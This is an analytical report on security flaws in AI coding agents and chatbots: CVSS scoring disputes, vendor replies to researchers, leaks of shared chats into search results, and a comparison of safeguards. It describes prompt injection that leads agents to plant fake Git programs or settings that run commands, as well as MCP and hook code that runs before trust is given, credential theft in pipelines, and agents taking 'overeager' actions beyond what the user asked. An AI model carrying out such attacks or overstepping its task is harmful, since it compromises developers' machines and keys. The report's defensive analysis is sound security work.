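Mend rates the Codex flaw 8.5 ("high"), while CISA rates it 9.8 ("critical"), and INCIBE repeats CISA's score. A company that patches critical flaws first would give this one lower priority if it relied on Mend's rating.

Mend's score of 8.5 and CISA's 9.8 aren't directly comparable because Mend's uses version 4 of the CVSS system and CISA's uses version 3.1. Under version 3, Mend gives the flaw 7.8, two points below CISA's score.

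For a flaw like this one, version 3.1 adds a number for the damage to a number for how easy the attack is, and rounds up. Mend and CISA agree on the damage, which contributes 5.9 because the attacker's code can do anything the user can. The second number is a product:

8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges needed × user interaction

CISA and Mend both rate the attack as easy (complexity 0.77) and possible without an account (privileges 0.85). CISA treats the flaw as reachable over a network (0.85) without any user action (0.85), which gives an exploitability score of 3.9. Mend treats it as local (0.55) and requiring user action (0.62), which gives 1.8.

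The four possible combinations produce these scores under version 3.1:

| | No user action needed | User action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable over a network | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Local | 8.4 | 7.8 |

Mend's reading fits better. FIRST, the nonprofit that maintains CVSS, tells analysts in its *User Guide* (2019) to score a flaw as local if a user must download or receive malicious content, even if the content came from a website. The guide's example is a malicious document, and a malicious project is much the same, because the user has to download it and then start Codex in it.

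CISA's claim that no user action is needed is even harder to defend. According to the official description of the flaw, the attack begins "when a user runs the codex command", which is an action, even if an ordinary one. Version 4 has a "passive" category for routine actions a user takes without knowing the danger, and Mend uses it.

CISA's reading makes more sense for a build pipeline that runs Codex on strangers' code with nobody present, a danger Mill and Vanunu mention. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) allows separate scores when a flaw differs between product versions or platforms, and recommends the highest if only one is published. It isn't clear that a pipeline counts as a different platform, but publishing two labelled scores would have been more useful than either one alone.

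The same problem affects CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code's MCP approval flaw. Its severity rating of 8.7, as listed by the threat-tracking site OffSeq, counts a downloaded project as a network attack. Changing only that choice to "local" would lower the rating to 8.5. So in version 4 the choice between "network" and "local" hardly affects the score, and most of the difference between 8.5 and 9.8 has other causes.

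Anthropic scored the approved-website flaw, CVE-2026-54316, at 6.0 ("medium") under version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 9.1 ("critical") under version 3.1. In the Korean news report *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*, 송 (2026) warns against comparing the scores directly because they use different versions. However, a company's security staff may see only one of them.

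Because CVSS scores don't measure how likely an attack is, FIRST advises companies not to judge risk by the basic score alone. For the Codex flaw, GCVE also shows an estimate from a separate system, EPSS, of the chance that attackers will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. On October 19, 2026, that estimate was about 6.6%, higher than for roughly 94% of the flaws in EPSS.

### The case for blaming the user

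The developers' argument is strongest when someone made a real choice and the product did what they chose. A person who shares a chat creates a public page. A programmer who marks a folder as trusted allows its settings to run, and could have read them first. Whoever sets up a pipeline decides which strangers can start the agent and which keys it can use. No developer can offer a tool that runs programs and also guarantee that nobody will run a harmful one.

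Anthropic has consistently applied this argument to trusted folders. According to 송, security researcher Kevin Breen found that a malicious change to a project the developer already trusted could make Claude Code start a program before the developer typed anything. Anthropic replied that Claude Code was working as designed, much as it had told Adversa and Mindgard.

OpenAI gave Novee a similar answer about the workflow that ran Codex twice in one folder. According to Novee, OpenAI said the sandbox had behaved exactly as documented. That may well be true, since the first run wrote its instructions within the sandbox's limits. The mistake was in how the workflow combined the two runs.

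But OpenAI had made that mistake in its own repository. If the people who build an agent can't combine its parts safely, it's hard to blame a customer who copies them. Besides separating the two runs, OpenAI removed Codex's administrator rights and put it in a read-only sandbox. It also began advising customers to run Codex as the last step of a job. 송 points out that these are changes to a workflow and its documentation, so customers have no new version to install.

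### What the vendors told Cymulate

*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber's account of research at the security company Cymulate, describes a problem shared by several agents on Windows. When these agents needed a helper program such as Git, they looked in the project folder before the places where Windows keeps installed programs. If the project contained a fake copy, the agent would run it.

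OpenAI closed the report about its Codex desktop app as "Not Applicable" on March 10, 2026. It reasoned that anyone who could remotely replace Git on a victim's computer already had access to that computer. That reasoning would hold if the attacker had to replace the installed program, but Kalendarov and colleagues replied that the attacker only had to put a fake Git in a project and wait for someone to download the project. OpenAI reviewed the reply and kept its decision.

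Cursor's maker said that findings that required a malicious program "lack an attack vector". But the researchers had shown that prompt injection could get Cursor's agent to create that program. They say the company never answered this point.

Google accepted the Gemini CLI report as valid but had not released a patch when the research came out. GitHub paid a reward for the Copilot CLI report but rated the flaw low severity and did not promise a fix. That rating is surprising, because the fake program ran before Copilot displayed its prompt about trusting the folder. Under the rule Anthropic used in 2025, letting code run before the user answers that prompt counts as a flaw.

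Amazon's response went furthest. Its coding tool Kiro had a different weakness. Prompt injection could make the agent edit a settings file so that a command ran the next time the user opened the folder. Because the user had already trusted the folder, Amazon could have given the same answer Anthropic gave Breen. Instead, it made Kiro ask the user before such edits and published a CVE with a score of 8.8.

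One difference between the two cases helps Anthropic. A colleague may review a change that a person proposes, but nobody reviews an edit that an agent makes on its own. Review gives no protection, however, if a developer opens the proposed change in Claude Code to review it, since the program would start before the review.

Cymulate sells tests for these attacks and has an interest in making the vendors look careless, but its account of their replies is specific and dated. The same companies have been more receptive in other cases. OpenAI fixed a Codex flaw that Pillar Security reported and paid a reward for it, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google called one of Pillar's reports on Antigravity "of exceptional quality" but left both flaws unpatched because it thought they were hard to exploit.

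| Case | What the developer said | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT checkbox | OpenAI first called the label clear, then said people could too easily share by accident | Removed the option |
| Shared Claude chats | Anthropic said users had passed on the links | Now says every shared chat carries noindex |
| Grok chats | xAI gave no public explanation | Announced nothing |
| Claude Code hooks | Anthropic said its dialog hadn't explained the risk properly | Rewrote the warning |
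| Claude Code, trusted projects | Anthropic said it worked as designed | Later described a fuller dialog |
| Codex, two runs | OpenAI said the sandbox worked as documented | Changed its own workflow and its advice |
| Codex app, fake Git | OpenAI said the attacker would already have access | Nothing by the time of Cymulate's account |
| Gemini CLI, folder trust in pipelines | Google gave the advisory a score of 10.0 | Changed the default, though this broke existing jobs |

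### Testing the argument on ChatGPT's checkbox

OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT checkbox because people could too easily share things by accident, even though nobody had to tick it to share a chat. OpenAI could easily have blamed users for ticking it, but apparently did not consider their choice enough to settle who was responsible.

OpenAI thereby accepted the critics' main claim, that a developer is partly responsible for mistakes its design makes likely. It applies more strongly to the Codex app, because someone who opened a folder there saw nothing about running a program from it, while people who ticked the box had at least seen a sentence about search engines.

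The comparison has limits. OpenAI lost very little by removing the checkbox, since few people wanted it, and reporters had already found real people's secrets in Google. Many teams rely on hooks and MCP servers, and removing them would hurt people who use them safely. A developer can reasonably consider how useful a feature is before removing it over a mistake that some users will make.

The answer to that question depends on the flaw. Another prompt for a trusted project's MCP servers might only add to those that people approve without reading. But the agent could avoid the fake copy of Git if it stopped looking for programs in the project folder. Hardly anyone would miss that behavior, so I think OpenAI had a much weaker case for refusing than Anthropic did.

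Users also can't take responsibility for a risk they don't know about. According to Kalendarov and colleagues, GitHub doesn't publish reports it rates as low severity. Copilot users on Windows therefore couldn't have learned from GitHub's official channels that they could run an attacker's program before seeing the trust prompt.

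## Which safeguards would have prevented these incidents?

A noindex instruction that crawlers could read would have kept most of the exposed Grok and Claude chats out of search results. Many of the coding-agent flaws would have been harmless if the agents had ignored a project's settings until the user trusted the project. No single safeguard would have prevented every incident, and nearly all the safeguards make the product less convenient or more work to run.

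The table assumes that each safeguard works as intended.

| Safeguard | What it would have stopped | What it would not have stopped | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noindex that crawlers can read | Most search listings of Bard, Grok and Claude chats | Listings of ChatGPT chats whose users ticked the box; archive copies | Crawlers can read the full chats |
| Sign-in for named people | Search listings and archive copies of chats shared this way | Recipients copying the text | Recipients need an account |
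| Expiry dates | Access through old, forgotten links | Listing or copying before the link expires | Links that people still use stop working |
| A warning about search engines | Some sharing by Grok and Claude users who expected privacy | Much of the ChatGPT exposure, since the box mentioned web searches | More text in the sharing window |
| Detection of secrets before sharing | Some exposed passwords, keys and ID numbers | Most personal stories and confidential work | False alarms |
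| Regular checks of search results | Probably the second Claude exposure and much of Grok's | The first listings | Staff time |
| Loading nothing from a project before trust | Codex's settings-folder flaw; Claude Code's MCP, API key and Git flaws; Gemini CLI's folder-trust flaw | The Claude Code hooks that ran after the user said yes | Broken pipelines; restricted features |
| Asking again when approved content changes | Malicious changes to a project the user already trusts | A project that is malicious from the start | More prompts |
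| Checking downloads against their pins | Plugin4Shell | Malicious code the reviewer missed; unpinned plugins | Very little |
| Isolating the agent | Much of the damage from faulty command checks | Programs that start outside the sandbox | Setup work; blocked network access |
| Keeping publishing keys out of reach of jobs that read strangers' text | The Cline theft and similar attacks on the developers' own repositories | Theft of the key to the AI service | More complicated pipelines |

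### Keeping shared chats out of search results

Anthropic's robots.txt file blocked Google's crawler from Claude's shared chats, so the crawler could not read any noindex instruction on them. Developers can test for this mistake before release. Google gives site owners a tool that shows a page as its crawler received it and a report of pages where it found noindex. Sharing a test chat and inspecting it takes a few minutes and would have revealed the block on Claude's pages and the missing noindex instruction on Grok's.

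Noindex would not have helped ChatGPT users who ticked the checkbox, because OpenAI meant those pages to be searchable. OpenAI now describes shared pages as "not intended for search-engine indexing" but doesn't explain how it keeps them out. Even when a search engine can read a noindex rule, compliance is voluntary. Google warns that other search engines may interpret the rule differently, and Anthropic notes that it doesn't affect copies saved by archives.

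One test before release isn't enough, because websites change. In February 2024, the month Google renamed Bard to Gemini, Google's search engine again listed chat pages from the company's own chatbot, less than five months after the Bard cleanup. Bing listed Gemini chat pages too. Google had a robots.txt file in place from February 8, according to Search Engine Journal, but on February 13 its search engine was still showing three of the pages and Bing was showing one.

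A company could search for its own shared links every week at almost no cost. At xAI, this could have revealed the Grok chats in January 2025, when users were already pointing them out, seven months before Forbes counted them. Such a search can miss pages, so an empty result doesn't prove that the chats are safe. It also finds exposed chats only after strangers could have seen them.

### Limiting who can open a chat

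Requiring a sign-in keeps crawlers out, and Anthropic now offers this on every Claude plan, including the free one. According to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*, inviting people by email is the default way to share a chat. Each invitation works only for the address the sender entered, so a recipient who posts the link on a forum doesn't expose the conversation.

This is less convenient than a public link, because the recipient needs a Claude account under that exact address and the sender can't invite people from the mobile app. Someone in a hurry may prefer a public link, which Claude still offers on personal plans.

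Claude is the only one of the four chatbots whose help pages describe inviting named people from a personal account.

| Personal accounts | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | Pages "not intended" for indexing | Noindex on every public chat | Links posted publicly may appear | Not mentioned on the sharing page |
| Named people only | No | Yes, by default | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
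| Expiry of public links | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | After six months, according to an older page |
| Turning off a link | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gemini's six-month limit comes from a Google help page that appears to be out of date, because it still tells users with some work accounts to export responses instead of sharing them. Links from DuckDuckGo's chatbot service expire sooner, after 30 days, according to *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai*.

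Link expiry wouldn't have prevented the exposures, since search engines can list a link while it still works. Some of the Claude chats found in July 2026 were only weeks old. But expiry reduces how much a single mistake can expose. Someone who shares one chat a week for two years would have 104 working links without expiry, about 26 with a six-month limit and four or five with a 30-day limit. Expiry would inconvenience people who share a chat in an article or a course and want the link to keep working.

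Users can delete links themselves, but the instructions aren't always clear. According to the older Gemini page, deleting a chat also deletes its public link, but according to a newer Google page, the link remains. Someone who relied on the older page could delete a sensitive chat and leave it publicly accessible.

Anthropic restricts sharing more tightly on workplace accounts. Team and Enterprise members can't create public links, and they can invite outsiders only if an administrator allows it. If the administrator later withdraws that permission, outsiders lose access to chats they could already open.

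Google expanded sharing in March 2026, when it announced public links to Gemini conversations for work and school accounts, off by default (*Workspace admins can allow Gemini app conversation sharing for their organizations*, 2026). According to Google's *Turn Conversation sharing on or off*, switching the feature off leaves existing links working until someone deletes them. An administrator who turned off sharing after a leak would therefore stop new links but leave the leaked ones working.

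OpenAI restricts workspace links to members of the same workspace, but its help pages are inconsistent about whether those members can see messages added after sharing. According to the general page, a workspace link can include these messages, but according to the *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)*, they stay out until the user creates or updates a link. Until OpenAI resolves this, it is safer to assume that colleagues can read everything added to a shared chat.

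### Warnings and scans before sharing

xAI did publish a warning about search engines, though not where users were likely to see it. In a list of questions and answers dated May 12, 2025, xAI (2025) tells users that search engines may index a link they post publicly, for example on social media. If that wording is as old as the page's date, it was there three months before Forbes reported the exposure. But few people read a help page before pressing a share button. The warning also wouldn't have alerted Nathan Lambert, the researcher who was surprised to find his chats in Google, because he had shared them with his team.

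A warning in the sharing window would reach more people and would probably have prevented some of the Grok and Claude exposures. But a developer shouldn't rely on a warning alone. ChatGPT's checkbox had one and, as Willison argued, many users skip or misunderstand such text.

Letting users share only part of a conversation may work better than warning them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Duck.ai all let users share a single response instead of the whole conversation, which helps most with long chats.

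Software could also scan a conversation for secrets before creating the link. The four chatbots' sharing pages don't mention such a scan, and OpenAI asks users to leave out passwords, health details and other sensitive information themselves. A scan would work best on passwords and access keys because many have a recognizable format, and someone sharing a chat by mistake isn't trying to disguise them.

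Most private information is harder for software to recognize. In Mollaeefar and colleagues' study of about 100,000 shared chats, credentials, official or account identifiers and contact details together made up about 22% of the private details. Software that caught all of these would still miss a description of a family conflict. A language model could look for such descriptions, but the one used in the study missed many private details and raised many false alarms. If a sharing window raised as many, people would soon learn to dismiss its warnings.

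### Waiting for trust and asking again

All three makers of the main coding agents now have a way to ignore a project's settings until the user trusts the project. However, Gemini CLI's trust feature is off by default, and according to an August 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code didn't check trust when it ran without a user present. A pipeline that runs Claude Code on strangers' code therefore needs some other protection.

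Declining to trust a project also has drawbacks. According to Google, Gemini CLI doesn't load even the user's own custom commands in an untrusted folder, and it prompts the user before using any tool. These limits make sense for a stranger's project, but an impatient user may choose "trust" to avoid them.

In a pipeline, the trust feature makes Gemini CLI stop with an error if nobody has marked the folder as trusted. That is inconvenient, but the maintainers can see what went wrong, which they can't always do when Google's stricter tool list causes a failure.

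None of these safeguards protects a user who trusts a malicious project. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs showed that Codex and Claude Code could run a trusted project's code before the user typed a request. Codex ran the code as an MCP server. In Claude Code, a project setting affected which program the agent started when it checked Git.

As a second safeguard, Codex now requires users to review hooks before it runs them. Datadog Security Labs notes that this review covers a hook's definition but not the contents of any file the hook refers to. Codex had no second review for MCP servers.

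An agent could save a hash of the approved settings, check the current settings against it each time it starts, and ask for approval again if they have changed. The fix for Plugin4Shell similarly compares a plugin with its pin. For plugins, this check would rarely interrupt users, because a pinned version should never change.

Mindgard's expectation of few extra prompts is reasonable for settings files. But a settings file may start a script elsewhere in the project, and developers may edit that script every day. An agent that checks only the settings would miss an attacker's change to the script, but if it also checks the script, users will see many more prompts.

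### How well people and software review commands

Extra prompts help only if people read them. Anthropic tested this in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced an ordinary command in a permission prompt with a dangerous one. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. The AI reviewer in auto mode caught 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

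Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company was testing its own product, and the paid testers may have been less careful than developers protecting their own machines. But the difference is so large that approval prompts look like a weak main defense, at least when people see dozens of them.

Auto mode still let through about one in nine dangerous commands. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that in other Anthropic measurements, auto mode missed 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments.

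The programs in Datadog's tests started before the user had given the AI model any work, so neither a careful user nor auto mode would have had a command to review.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code in manual mode now asks before running any command it can't fully analyze, even if the user has already allowed part of it. This would help against a flaw like the one in Gemini CLI's list of allowed commands, but not if the agent misread a command without realizing it.

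### Isolating the agent

Codex runs commands in a sandbox without network access by default. The same limit on Gemini CLI would have stopped the theft of credentials in Tracebit's demonstration.

According to OpenAI, commands in the default sandbox also can't change the project's Git data or the folder that holds Codex's project settings. This keeps a deceived agent from planting settings for the next session. The protected files don't include AGENTS.md, the guidance file that carried instructions from one run to the next in OpenAI's own pipeline, so preventing that attack would still have required OpenAI to separate the two runs.

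Claude Code's sandbox for commands is optional. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. A developer whose project downloads other software or uses a company database will soon run into its network limits. But a sandbox also lets the agent run more commands without asking for permission.

Some developers will turn protections off to save time. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a file that company administrators can distribute to keep employees from disabling approvals in Codex or giving the agent full access to the machine.

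A sandbox protects only against programs that run inside it. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox covers the commands that the model generates, so it probably doesn't cover an MCP server that Codex starts by itself. Sandboxes also didn't protect against Gemini CLI's folder-trust flaw or the flaw in Claude Code's file reader.

Running the whole agent in a separate virtual machine or container closes many of these gaps, but an attacker can still steal whatever is inside. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything in a container where Codex has full access, including Codex's own credentials.

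It helps to keep valuable credentials where a coding agent can't reach them. In Claude's cloud sessions, the user's GitHub credentials never enter the machine where the agent works. The agent gets a temporary credential for that session, and a separate service adds the real one when it passes requests to GitHub. According to Anthropic's account of the design, that service first checks what the agent is trying to do, such as whether it is sending changes to the permitted branch. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes configured secrets available while it prepares the machine and removes them before the agent starts work.

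### Keeping keys away from strangers' text

For pipelines, Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of three capabilities. The rule closely resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta" but also includes the ability to change things.

Suppose a project uses an agent to label bug reports. The agent has to read strangers' text, and somebody or something has to change the labels. The maintainers could split the work into two jobs:

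1. The first job reads the report and chooses one label from a fixed list. It has no access to the project's GitHub token.
2. The second job checks that the label is on the list and applies it. It holds a token that can change labels but not code, and it never reads the report.

A successful prompt injection could then make the first job choose the wrong label, but it couldn't publish a new version of the software. However, the pipeline is more complicated, with two jobs to maintain, and the agent has less freedom to write a helpful reply.

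The separation also has to cover indirect routes. In Google's Gemini CLI repository, keeping the publishing key out of the first job's settings would not have been enough, because that job's token could be used to start a more powerful job. Similarly, this safeguard would have stopped the Cline theft only if the issue-sorting job had no way to reach the publishing key through another job.

The first job still needs a key to the AI company's service, so it can't fully follow Microsoft's rule. Microsoft advises using a separate key for each workflow and watching for unfamiliar internet addresses or sudden increases in use. With separate keys, the maintainers can cancel a stolen one without disrupting other work. Microsoft also suggests telling the model to treat issues and comments as data, not instructions, but only as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks.

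### Testing before and after release

Outside researchers found most of the flaws in coding agents, and the developers encourage this by paying rewards. Google credited Meged and Lisichkin, who reported the Gemini CLI flaws through its Vulnerability Rewards Program. Microsoft reported the file-reader flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. Rewards give researchers a reason to report flaws privately. However, researchers mostly find these flaws in products that people are already using, and a company can still reject a report.

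Google and OpenAI develop Gemini CLI and Codex in public, so some routine testing is also visible. In February 2026, the Gemini CLI contributor galz10 (2026) proposed replacing a vague message, "Some features may be disabled," with a list of what the agent ignores in an untrusted folder. The change's checklist includes updating the documentation and adding tests if needed. A fix to Codex's handling of trusted folders, which had ignored some of the user's sandbox settings, came with new automated tests.

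When developers rerun such tests after later changes to check that an old fault hasn't returned, they call them regression tests. One might have caught the mistake in Google's pipelines, where Gemini CLI ignored the list of permitted tools because a setting had a new name. The test would have had to use Google's actual workflow file and check that the agent could not use a forbidden tool, because a test with a newly written settings file would have passed despite the mistake.

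A developer could test a coding agent by making every project setting that can start a program start a harmless one, then opening the project in the agent and leaving the trust question unanswered. If any of the programs ran, the developer would hold back the release. Repeating only the reported attack would be too narrow a test, since Anthropic's first, incomplete fix for Claude Code's Git flaw would have passed it.

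AI models can help with this work, although Microsoft's experience suggests that they need good access. Its researchers first had a frontier model probe Claude Code's GitHub action from the outside, and it found nothing useful in an hour. They then gave the model the action's code, directed its work and checked its findings, and together they found the file-reader flaw. It is unclear how much the code and the guidance each contributed, but Anthropic could have given a model both before release.
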